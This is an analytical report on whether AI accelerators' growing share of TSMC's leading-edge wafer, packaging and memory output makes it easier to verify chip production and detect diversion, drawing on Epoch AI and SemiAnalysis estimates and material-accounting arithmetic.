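# Does AI's dominance of leading-edge chip output make hardware-based verification easier?

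## What is hardware-based verification, and why would the make-up of chip output matter to it?

Hardware-based verification means checking claims about AI chips, or about what their owners do with them, by tracking the chips or by using functions built into them. A government may want to know whether chips sold to a firm in Malaysia are still in Malaysia. Two rival states that agree to limit the AI systems they train may each want evidence that the other is complying. The subject moved from research papers into practical politics after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of the most powerful AI chips to China.

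Over the same years, AI chips have taken a fast-growing share of what the most advanced chip factories produce. It is unclear whether this makes verification easier. If a factory makes little besides AI chips, an inspector has few other chips to confuse them with. But if AI buyers want nearly everything the factory can make, the chips may become so scarce and expensive that more people try to evade the rules. Weighing these effects requires a rough understanding of how AI chips are made and sold.

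### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is an accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Google's TPUs are another kind of accelerator. Nvidia designs the H100 but leaves the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues put TSMC's share of the foundry market for processes of 10 nanometres and below at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung holding the rest. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

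The foundry prints many copies of the design onto a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, and then cuts the wafer into dies, each of which is one chip. The H100's die is so large that a wafer has room for roughly sixty. Foundries name each generation of process in nanometres, although the number no longer matches the size of any feature on the chip. "Leading edge" means the most advanced processes in volume production, which in 2026 are TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre families. The H100 was made on an older family, so a count of this year's leading-edge wafers would miss it, along with much of the stock of accelerators already in use.

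To become a usable accelerator, a bare die needs very fast memory close by. In most accelerators this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that companies such as SK Hynix and Samsung supply. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS process, joins the logic die and the memory into one unit. Packaging matters to verification because it gives an observer another place to count chips.

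Up to this point only a handful of companies have handled the chip, but the number then grows. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, described the rest of the route to Tavenner in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Chip designers often do not sell to the final user. An accelerator may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre, and every sale is a chance for diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to an unauthorised user or country. Most of this happens outside the United States, where American investigators are less able to notice or step in.

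Verifiers might want to know how many accelerators the factories make and for which designers, and only a few firms would need to disclose this. They might also want to know where each accelerator is a year after its sale, but a reseller unknown to the foundry may have that information.

### Records, chip functions and enforcement

"Hardware-based verification" covers several different kinds of activity. The simplest is record-keeping. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry of AI chips. In the version that Ansari (2026) describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, each chip carries a unique identifier, and the registry tracks it from fabrication through deployment to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari rates a registry as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. However, an entry is only as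 accurate as the last declaration. If a reseller registers a thousand accelerators at a warehouse in one country and then trucks them to another, the registry will still list them at the warehouse until somebody visits it.

On-chip mechanisms are meant to close that gap by having the chip supply evidence. They rely on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or state. According to Ansari, the H100 already has the features this requires. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each GPU during manufacturing. When the GPU starts up, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and it can then issue a signed report for a separate trusted processor to check. A remote party that receives a valid report has good reason to think it is dealing with that particular chip, running unaltered firmware.

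*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what engineers might build on this base. A chip could help its owner prove how much computing a training run used, or which accelerators were wired together for it. It could report its location, for instance by answering a trusted server so quickly that it must be nearby, since no signal travels faster than light. Under offline licensing, the most forceful option, a chip would work only while it held a valid licence.

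Few of these functions are ready to use for verification. Ansari sorted twenty proposed mechanisms by readiness, and those that governments or companies could use today are mostly administrative: billing records from cloud providers, power monitoring, physical inspection, and export controls. Meters that count a chip's operations still need research. One estimate that Ansari cites is that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip functions, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. Nvidia built the H100's existing security features to protect cloud customers who share machines with strangers. Those features do not protect the GPU against an owner who can physically tamper with it, which is the main threat a verifier has to worry about.

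Most current policy in this area is aimed at enforcing export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. Ansari points out that the controls assume end use can be checked after the sale but provide no way to check it. Records and chip functions might provide one.

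Both are now moving into practice. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. It is not yet law. The Act leaves the method open. Its March 2026 text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*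 (Rehman, 2026), counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism", as it does firmware.

The export controls that hardware-based verification would serve have changed almost every year. BIS issued the first set on 7 October 2022, covering advanced computing chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking for China and a few other countries, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). In November 2023 a licence requirement took effect for firms with headquarters in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, wherever those firms operate. In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and four months later announced that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 BIS moved Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case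 review. One condition, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, is a certification that supply in the United States is sufficient, so approval depends partly on how scarce the chips are. The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for chips bound for data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, and for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It also formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule.

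A barred company can use an accelerator over the internet while the chip sits in the data centre named on its paperwork, so even a perfect location check would not detect this use.

### Why chips at all

The idea of governing AI through its hardware is older than the controls. Sastry and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Tim Hwang as among the first to draw attention to it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued that hardware could support checkable claims about how an organisation uses its computing power, and placed hardware beside institutions and software as a means to that end. The fullest statement came in 2024 from Sastry and colleagues themselves, who compared the inputs to AI on four properties. Computing power came out high on every one:

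- It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.
- It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object.
- It is quantifiable, because one can count chips and measure what they do.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, with ASML, TSMC and Nvidia each dominating a step.

Data and algorithms scored low on detectability, and anyone with a copy can pass them on. Hardware-based verification relies heavily on concentrated chip production, which may not last. Ansari calls the whole scheme contingent on that concentration, since a state that builds its own advanced foundries no longer needs outside permission or reports to an outside registry.

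None of the four properties refers to AI's share of leading-edge output. TSMC would know who had ordered each wafer even if accelerators made up only a twentieth of its production. O'Gara and colleagues cite a different share, an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. They infer that rules for these chips need hardly affect the rest of the industry. That figure counts every kind of chip, including the simple controllers in washing machines. The share at issue here is AI's share of output from the few most advanced processes, which is large and may affect how hard it is to hide a batch of accelerators.

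### Two rival answers

The argument that a high AI share makes verification easier has three premises. Counting accelerators at the factory requires telling them apart from other chips made on the same processes. A higher AI share means fewer of those other chips. And when a foundry has fewer kinds of customer, regulators have fewer parties to deal with.

Suppose leading-edge factories make 100,000 wafers a month and someone passes off 2,000 wafers of AI accelerators as phone processors. If AI takes 30% of output, the false order is about 3% of the 70,000 wafers of supposedly ordinary chips, and could be mistaken for a good month in the phone market. If AI takes 90%, the order is a fifth of the remaining 10,000 wafers, and phone makers' sales will not account for it. AI's share of output also matters to US law, which presumes that certain advanced chips from designers without approval are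 data-centre AI chips. The new November rule narrows the ways in which foundries and packaging firms may rebut that presumption. When fewer ordinary chips are made, the presumption will catch fewer of them by mistake.

However, a high AI share can also make cheating harder to detect if someone under-reports accelerators instead of mislabelling them, because 2,000 missing wafers are about 7% of 30,000 accelerator wafers but only 2% of 90,000. Nor does a high AI share guarantee that few parties are involved, since several companies may each design their own accelerators. The largest gap in the argument is that it covers only the factory. Any conclusion about smuggling also depends on assuming that what is learned there still holds after the chips are sold.

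The argument from evasion starts from the buyer. It holds that AI takes nearly all leading-edge output because demand exceeds supply, that the shortage raises what barred buyers will pay, and that larger profits attract more smugglers. A simple inequality shows where it meets its rival. Let P be the price that a barred buyer pays for an accelerator, C the lawful price, s the cost of moving it, q the chance of getting caught and F the loss that follows. Diversion pays when

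P − C − s > q × F.

Both arguments can be right, because scarcity affects the left-hand side and better verification affects q. The question is which effect is larger. Better factory counts don't help enforcement if q stays the same because nobody checks after the sale.

The evasion argument also has weaknesses. A high AI share does not imply a shortage, since AI could take 90% of leading-edge output without one if phone makers moved to older processes. A shortage also raises the price for lawful buyers, and if the smuggler's selling price P and cost C rise by the same amount, the smuggler's margin does not change. The argument holds only if the gap between them widens, as it would if Nvidia held its list price down and rationed chips, so that anyone with an allocation could resell at a profit.

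A narrowing gap between outsiders' estimates of accelerator output and designers' reported sales, as AI's share of leading-edge output rises, would support the simplification argument. To support it for enforcement, we would also want smuggling cases in which factory records would have pointed to the missing chips. Cases in which the foundry's count was right, the designer's first sale was lawful and the chips vanished two sales later would be evidence against it.

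If the evasion argument is right, the premium on smuggled chips and the share of chips diverted should rise when delivery times lengthen and fall when supply eases. Flat or falling diversion through years of rising AI share would count against it. This is hard to test because the rules changed during the same period, opening a lawful route to the H200 in January 2026 and narrowing the remote one in November, and each change alters what a smuggled chip is worth. Also, no one observes diversion directly. Feldgoise compares it to an iceberg and says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% lies below the waterline. A rise in known cases could be due to more smuggling or just to more investigators.

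## How much leading-edge chip output goes to AI?

Both the simplification argument and the evasion argument depend on AI taking a large share of leading-edge output. Published estimates of that share range from about 10% to 86%, mostly because they measure different things. The low figures are for 2025 and give accelerators' share of all wafers made at 3 to 5 nanometres (nm). The high figures are forecasts for TSMC's 3 nm process alone, and they also count other chips used in AI data centres.

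### Wafers in 2025

The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, and covers the four largest AI chip designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Epoch first estimated that in 2025 these companies used about 12% of the world's 3–5 nm wafers, over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity, and over 90% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value.

TSMC does not publish the number of wafers it makes for each customer, so Epoch AI had to estimate both the number used for AI and the total. For the total, it divided the revenue TSMC reports for each process by an estimated price per wafer. Its later methodology uses a middle price of $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $17,500 for a 5 nm one. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about $6.6 billion from 3 nm wafers and $10.8 billion from 5 nm, or roughly 332,000 and 617,000 wafers. To include other manufacturers, Epoch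 then divides by TSMC's share of world capacity at these processes, which it puts at about 90%, and gets just over a million wafers for the quarter.

The numerator is harder, because companies report revenue for whole divisions and not for each accelerator. Epoch divided that revenue by estimated prices to get a number of chips, and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It then converted chips into wafers:

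wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share that survive packaging).

If a wafer has room for 60 large dies, 70% of them work and 97% of those survive packaging, it produces about 41 accelerators. A million accelerators would then need about 24,500 wafers. Epoch says yields at these processes typically lie between 50% and 85%, which would put the number of wafers needed between about 20,000 and 34,000.

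The foundry also finishes a die months before anyone buys the accelerator that contains it. Epoch first assumed a lag of about 16 weeks, so it compared accelerators sold in 2025 with wafers made between roughly September 2024 and August 2025. It estimated total output in that window at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, 12% of which is roughly 400,000.

The later methodology shortens the lag to ten weeks and gives a share of about 10%. The share is lower mainly because the total wafer count is larger, and the number of AI wafers hardly changes. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to about 3.8 million wafers for the calendar year, and a tenth of that is 380,000. Epoch also estimates that the four designers spent $7.0 billion on logic wafers, which would buy 400,000 at $17,500 each.

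Epoch's figures for 2024 are less consistent. The methodology gives 7.1%, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11% for both years. The lower figure fits Epoch's spending estimate better, since $3.1 billion of logic in 2024 buys about 177,000 wafers at the same wafer price, or 7% of that year's 2.5 million. If the lower figure is right, the number of wafers going into these accelerators more than doubled in a year.

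Nearly every input is uncertain, so Epoch ran a Monte Carlo simulation that calculated the share 10,000 times, each time drawing every input from a plausible range. It reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. The first version drew each input independently, which can make the range too narrow if several guesses are wrong in the same direction. The denominator has some outside support. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, counted about 1.19 million 3 nm wafers at TSMC in 2025, compared with about 1.28 million by Epoch's method.

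The 10–12% figure is probably a low estimate of everything AI used in 2025, though a reasonable one for the accelerators of the four main designers. Epoch AI says its count omits accelerators designed by Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei and several others, as well as the ordinary processors and networking chips used alongside accelerators in data centres.

### Packaging and memory

CoWoS and HBM have few uses outside AI, and the four designers' shares of them are far higher. Epoch's revised estimates are that the four accounted for about 87% of CoWoS capacity and about 90% of the $35 billion HBM market in 2025. Their share of HBM was 66% in 2024. Logic is a small part of what they spend on accelerators. In 2025 they spent $7.0 billion on logic wafers, compared with $8.3 billion on CoWoS and $31.5 billion on HBM.

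The four took 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next, then about 85% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC added packaging lines. Their share of HBM was about two thirds throughout 2024 and rose to 97% by the end of 2025. Epoch trusts its annual figures more than these quarterly ones, because a wrong guess about timing puts chips in the wrong quarter.

These figures probably understate AI's share, since the buyers that Epoch does not track are often AI companies too. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch could not attribute about 36% of HBM supply, worth about $2.65 billion. Chinese firms were stockpiling memory before US controls on HBM took effect at the end of December, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent them about 7 million stacks that month. The unattributed share of CoWoS is harder to interpret because Epoch measures capacity, and some packaging lines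 may have been idle.

Other analysts' estimates are similar to Epoch's. TrendForce, a market-research firm, put Nvidia's share of HBM spending in 2025 at 68%, and Epoch puts it at 69%. The gap is larger for Google's packaging demand, which JP Morgan puts at 96,000 wafers and Epoch at 81,000. JP Morgan lists those wafers under Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, so its figure may include chips that Broadcom makes for other companies.

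### The move to 3 nm

Until 2025, AI companies bought little of TSMC's most advanced output. Nvidia built its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs on 4 nm variants, which TSMC counts as part of its 5 nm generation, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. Most wafers from the newer 3 nm generation went into phones and PCs. Epoch thinks Apple alone probably used more of them in 2025 than all four AI chip designers combined.

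In 2026 the main AI accelerator families are moving to N3, TSMC's 3 nm process family, at nearly the same time. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report from March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) list Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350. Supporting chips are moving too, including Nvidia's Vera, the host processor in its Rubin systems, and the switches that connect GPUs. SemiAnalysis's model projects that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

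TSMC did not expect demand on this scale. The AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. It cannot add 3 nm lines quickly because it first has to build cleanrooms for them. Chiam and colleagues expected the existing lines to run above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC has been converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers. It is also building new 3 nm factories, which it does not normally do once a process has reached its planned capacity.

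AI therefore takes part of its growing share from phones. Chiam and colleagues put phone makers' N3 orders for 2026 at about 437,000 wafers. If a quarter of those wafers went to accelerators instead, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, provided there were enough memory and packaging. AI customers tend to get the capacity because they buy larger dies and more complex packaging, which bring in more revenue.

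The memory shortage may also free some of the wafers used for phones' logic chips. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones. This raises phone prices, so fewer people buy phones and phone makers order fewer logic chips. In March, SemiAnalysis saw signs that phone sales would fall by more than 10% in 2026, although phone makers had placed orders expecting slight growth.

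### Reconciling 12% with 60% and 86%

| What the estimate covers | Year | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm wafers worldwide; accelerators from four designers | 2025 | 10–12% | Epoch AI |
| CoWoS capacity; same four designers | 2025 | 87% to over 90% | Epoch AI |
| HBM by value; same four designers | 2025 | about 90% | Epoch AI |
| TSMC's N3 wafers; accelerators, host processors and networking | 2026 (forecast) | just under 60% | Chiam and colleagues |
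| Same | 2027 (forecast) | 86% | Chiam and colleagues |

Much of the gap between Epoch's 12% and SemiAnalysis's 60% exists because the two estimates cover different years. Nvidia is the largest AI customer, and none of its data-centre GPUs were made on N3 in 2025. Even a perfect count of that year's N3 wafers would have found AI in the minority.

Epoch and SemiAnalysis also use different denominators. Epoch divides by 3 nm and 5 nm wafers together, and only 37% of those were 3 nm in 2025, whereas the SemiAnalysis forecast covers 3 nm alone. The forecast can be roughly converted to Epoch's basis using TSMC's accounts for the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, 3 nm brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue and 5 nm brought in 28%, so at Epoch's prices slightly more than half of the combined wafers were 3 nm. If AI took just under 60% of the 3 nm wafers and no 5 nm wafers, its share of the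 combined total would be about 30%. The true share must be higher, because Nvidia still makes Blackwell on the 5 nm lines, and SemiAnalysis expects Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026. Prices may also have changed since 2025, so 30% is only a rough lower bound.

Finally, SemiAnalysis includes host processors and networking chips in its AI share, while Epoch leaves them out. These products are growing quickly. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that AI agents were reviving demand for ordinary processors in data centres. Counting processors as AI makes sense in a study of shortages, since they compete for the same wafers. But an inspector looking for accelerators has to tell them apart from processors, so 60% overstates the share that matters for counting.

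AI's share of 3–5 nm wafers rose from roughly 10% in 2025 to more than 30% in 2026, though part of that rise is due to the broader definition used for the 2026 figure.

### Apple and the 2 nm process

AI's position is weaker at 2 nm, which replaced N3 as TSMC's newest process when volume production began in late 2025. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, forecast in January 2026 that Apple would take 48% of 2 nm output, counting A16, a later variant for data-centre chips. That is a low share for Apple, which has usually bought more than half of each new process for the past decade, but it would leave only 52% for AI chip designers, other phone makers, PC chip designers and all other buyers.

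Accelerators have usually been made on a process one generation behind that of phone chips. A phone chip is small, so a foundry can get a good number of working ones from each wafer even while defects are still common. An accelerator die is many times larger, so a defect is more likely to ruin it. AMD is an exception in 2026, making the compute dies of its MI400 on 2 nm.

The N3 shortage is also pushing phone makers to 2 nm sooner, which raises AI's share of N3 but may lower its share of 2 nm. Kundojjala and colleagues expect phones to skip A16 and Apple to then take 67% of A14, the process TSMC plans to start making in volume in 2028. If they are right, AI's share of the newest process will rise and fall from one generation to the next.

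AI appears to take about half of leading-edge output in 2026, counting 3 nm and 2 nm together. The 2 nm process is still small. It brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8% in the third, when 3 nm brought in 33%. If AI takes just under 60% of 3 nm output, its share of the two processes combined is between 47%, if it uses no 2 nm wafers, and 58%, if it uses all the 2 nm wafers that Apple doesn't. These figures weight each process by revenue, which is a crude proxy for wafers. TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, so a forecast for 3 nm alone will be a weaker guide to the leading edge as a whole.

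### What TSMC's accounts show

TSMC reports revenue by product type as well as by process, and people often use its high-performance computing (HPC) category as a measure of AI. In the third quarter of 2026, HPC made up 68% of TSMC's $46.7 billion revenue and smartphones 21%, according to a Chinese transcript of its 15 October results call (张 2026, *台积电法说会*). In 2020, HPC made up 36% and smartphones 46%.

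But HPC is much broader than AI. It includes processors for PCs and servers, networking chips, and the chips in Apple's tablets and Macs. It also covers every process TSMC runs, including old ones. Epoch's estimates of what the four AI designers spent on logic wafers and CoWoS in 2025 total about $15 billion, or 12% of TSMC's $122 billion in revenue, while HPC was 58%. Some of this gap may be because Epoch's estimates are too low, but it is too large for HPC to be a good proxy for accelerators.

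Changes in TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing (HPC) are more informative than its level. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, TSMC's quarterly revenue grew by $13.6 billion, and about 95% of that growth came from HPC. Over the same period, 3 nm rose from 23% of wafer revenue (TSMC 2025) to 33%. Because total revenue also grew, revenue from 3 nm roughly doubled.

This gives a rough check on the SemiAnalysis forecast. If phone and PC companies spent as much on 3 nm as they had a year earlier, and AI took all of the growth, AI's share would now be 50% plus half its 2025 share. For example, a 2025 share of 15% would give about 58% now, close to the forecast of "just under 60%". But TSMC does not say who bought the extra wafers, and AI's share would be lower if phone and PC companies also bought more.

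TSMC's revenue from phone chips rose from about $9 billion in an average quarter of 2025 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even though their share of its total revenue fell from 29% to 21%. The number of phone wafers could still have fallen, since 2 nm wafers cost more. In TSMC's accounts so far, nearly all the revenue growth has come from AI.

### Samsung, Intel and other packaging firms

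AI's share of TSMC's output is close to its share of the world's if TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips. Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* puts TSMC at 72% of foundry revenue in the last quarter of 2025, Samsung at 7% and China's SMIC at 5%, counting old and new processes together. At 5 nm and below, Epoch estimates TSMC's share at 85% to 95%, with 90% as its central guess, and warns that the commonly cited 90% figure may include 7 nm capacity.

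Intel does not appear in Counterpoint's table, and most of what it makes is its own processors. It wants outside customers for its 18A-P process, which Kundojjala and colleagues describe as the first plausible alternative to TSMC that Apple has had since leaving Samsung in 2016. The amounts would be small at first. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that if Apple moved a fifth of its basic Mac chips to Intel, Intel would earn about $630 million, compared with the $24 billion Apple spent at TSMC in 2025. Samsung has better prospects in AI. It is due to make Tesla's next AI chips alongside TSMC, and it has won some work in Nvidia's data-centre supply chain.

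Packaging is spreading to more companies faster than wafer production is. TSMC has sent CoWoS work to outside firms such as ASE and Amkor, and Google and Amazon have begun using Intel's rival EMIB technology for some of their accelerators. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the CoWoS shortage was easing, but in July Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed alternatives. As these alternatives grow, CoWoS will account for a smaller share of AI chip packaging, so a count of accelerators based on CoWoS alone would miss more of them.

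### How reliable the forecasts are

AI's dominance of packaging and memory is well established. The estimates cover a completed year, several analysts agree on them, and plausible errors in yields or prices would not lower AI's estimated share from 90% to 50%.

The evidence for N3 is good but less direct. AI probably now takes more than half of N3 output, because TSMC's revenue from the process doubled after accelerator designers announced their move to it. Epoch AI's count ends with the last quarter of 2025, and no one has published a similar one for 2026. Epoch AI did expect AI's share of advanced logic to grow as accelerators moved to 3 nm.

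The 86% forecast for 2027 deserves more caution because SemiAnalysis's own forecasts are hard to reconcile. In January, Kundojjala and colleagues forecast that Nvidia would use more N3 wafers than Apple by the last quarter of 2027. Two months later, SemiAnalysis forecast that everything other than AI would together use 14% of N3 over the whole of that year. If both forecasts were right and Nvidia did not overtake Apple until the end of 2027, Nvidia's share would be below 14% for most of the year, even though its GPUs are the main source of growth on N3. More likely, SemiAnalysis raised its estimate of AI demand sharply within two months, and it could lower it again.

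Forecasts of this kind also rely on customers' stated purchase plans, which TSMC discounts. Wei said he believed each customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is aggressive about growth. TSMC checks on AI data centre construction to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. If data centres fall behind or investors lose patience with AI spending, some N3 wafers will go back to phones and PCs.

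New factories will not change AI's share of 3 nm output much in 2027. TSMC expects one new 3 nm plant in Tainan to start volume production in the first half of that year and one in Arizona in the third quarter, followed by another in Tainan and one in Japan in 2028. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, so AI's share of N3 will probably stay high for as long as accelerators remain on it. The share in 2027 will depend largely on how many phone makers have moved to 2 nm by then.

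## Does a high AI share make accelerators easier to count at the factory?

A high AI share makes it easier to spot accelerators passed off as other chips, but harder to spot accelerators missing from the declared AI output. A factory count also gives little information about who ends up with the accelerators. In the best-documented failure so far, TSMC made more than two million AI dies that ended up with Huawei, and there is no sign that any wafers were missing from its records.

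### How material accounting works

Nuclear inspectors keep track of uranium by material accounting, and the same method works for chips. Whatever enters a factory must leave as product, leave as scrap or still be there:

opening stock + receipts = shipments + scrap + closing stock + unexplained difference.

When chips move from the foundry to the packaging plant, and from there to the designer, both the sender and the receiver record the transfer, so an inspector can compare their records. A firm that wants to hide chips has to report scrap or stock that doesn't exist, or get its supplier or customer to falsify matching records. There will always be some unexplained difference in the counts, and inspectors worry only when it is larger than the normal error in measuring losses.

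That error varies a lot between stages. At the yields that Epoch AI considers typical for advanced processes, 1,000 wafers with room for 60 dies each would produce between 30,000 and 51,000 good dies. Packaging losses are much smaller. Epoch puts yields for CoWoS-S, the more mature version of TSMC's process, at 95% to 99%, so 40,000 dies would become 38,000 to 39,600 accelerators. (Yields were lower at first for CoWoS-L, which Nvidia uses for Blackwell.) An outsider who knew only the number of wafers could be off by a quarter in either direction, compared with about 2% for one who knew how many dies entered packaging. The foundry avoids both errors because it tests every die. Material accounting is therefore much stronger with the manufacturers' own records than with outside estimates.

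The delay between finishing a wafer and selling the accelerator can also make it look as if chips are missing. Epoch puts this delay at ten weeks, though it could plausibly be 8 to 14. If AI output is doubling every year, the wafers finished in any quarter will exceed what that quarter's sales required by about 14%, or by 11% to 21% across the range of delays. An inspector who ignored the delay would find a gap of that size every quarter even if nothing were missing.

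Inventory causes similar confusion. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, including $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch cites a report that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Anyone comparing wafers with sales would have counted those accelerators as missing.

Outsiders can still estimate chip counts when a company's disclosures are specific. In April 2025 new US restrictions blocked sales of the H20, a weaker GPU that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion worth of the chips. Epoch divided that sum by its estimate of what each chip cost to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 units, which matched independent reports.

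In the memory market, an imbalance pointed to real stockpiling by Chinese firms. The share of HBM that Epoch could not attribute fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2024, when those firms were stockpiling, to 15%, or about $940 million, in the next quarter. But Epoch warns that this share also includes buyers it does not track, idle capacity and its own errors. A gap in the accounts is a reason to investigate, but several innocent explanations usually have to be ruled out first.

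### What the foundry, the packaging plant and the memory maker know

A foundry knows which process it used, how many wafers it made, the area of each die and who placed the order. It may know little about what the die is for. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), contracts can prohibit a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The foundry may also ship bare dies for another firm to package. A customer could then order a die just small enough to avoid suspicion and have the packaging firm combine several into a powerful accelerator.

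The packaging plant is where interchangeable dies become individual products that can be numbered, and its staff know how many logic dies and memory stacks go into each unit. AI designers already took most CoWoS capacity in 2025, so an inspector there had far fewer unrelated chips to rule out than one in a foundry. These advantages, together with the smaller losses, make packaging the best single place to count accelerators.

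The main weakness of counting accelerators at the packaging stage is that the work is spreading to more firms. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200s destined for China. Some packaging firms may not report to Washington. The Chinese company Tongfu holds a permanent and irrevocable licence to AMD's packaging technology, which it can use for any customer at its plants in Suzhou and Penang. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* concludes that current US rules do not cover Tongfu.

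Memory makers know how much HBM they shipped and to whom. Since nearly all of it goes into accelerators, their records put an upper limit on how many accelerators anyone could have built. The limit is loose, because designs differ in how much memory they use. By Epoch's specifications, 288 million gigabytes of HBM is enough for one million of Nvidia's B300s, 1.5 million B200s or 3.6 million H100s. Buyers can also store memory for later, as the Chinese stockpile showed. And a few accelerators, such as Cerebras's wafer-sized chips, use no HBM.

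These records are most useful when checked against each other. If a designer reports a million B300s, the packaging plants should have finished the same number, the foundry should have shipped enough good dies, and the memory makers should have shipped about 288 million gigabytes plus a small allowance for failed packages. To hide 50,000 accelerators, the designer would need several companies, probably in different countries, to give consistent false figures.

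Wafers are becoming a better place to count accelerators as AI chips move to 3 nm. If the forecast of 86% for 2027 is right, AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm wafers will be about as high as its share of the company's CoWoS lines was in 2025. Yields will still be uncertain, and there will still be accelerators made on older processes.

### An illustration with one million wafers

Suppose a 3 nm line makes one million wafers a year and AI's share of them rises from 60% to 86%. Those shares are SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2026 and 2027, but the line and the error rates below are invented for illustration.

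As AI's share of one million wafers rises from 60% to 86%, non-AI output falls from 400,000 wafers to 140,000, which leaves much less room to pass off accelerators as other chips. But declared AI output grows from 600,000 wafers to 860,000, so if 1% of it can go missing unnoticed, the loss grows from 6,000 wafers to 8,600.

Chiam and colleagues' estimate for phone makers' wafers implies that about 109,000 wafers would yield 0.7 million Rubin GPUs, or 6.4 GPUs per wafer. At that ratio, the undetected loss rises from about 38,000 GPUs to about 55,000. The ratio covers only logic, but it probably includes the other 3 nm chips in a Rubin system, such as host processors and network switches. A Rubin GPU has two large compute dies, so a wafer used only for GPU dies, with about 41 usable, would be enough for about 20 GPUs. A thief who took only GPU dies might therefore get around three times as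 many GPUs per wafer as the ratio implies.

Whether the rise in AI's share helps overall depends on how well the inspector can check each stream. Let W be the number of wafers, s AI's share, a the fraction of declared AI output that can go missing unnoticed, and b the fraction of the other output that could secretly be accelerators. Then

undetected wafers = W × [a × s + b × (1 − s)].

Raising s reduces the total only if b is greater than a. The table shows three cases.

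| Error on AI output (a) | Error on other output (b) | Undetected at 60% AI | Undetected at 86% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10,000 wafers | 10,000 wafers |
| 1% | 5% | 26,000 wafers | 15,600 wafers |
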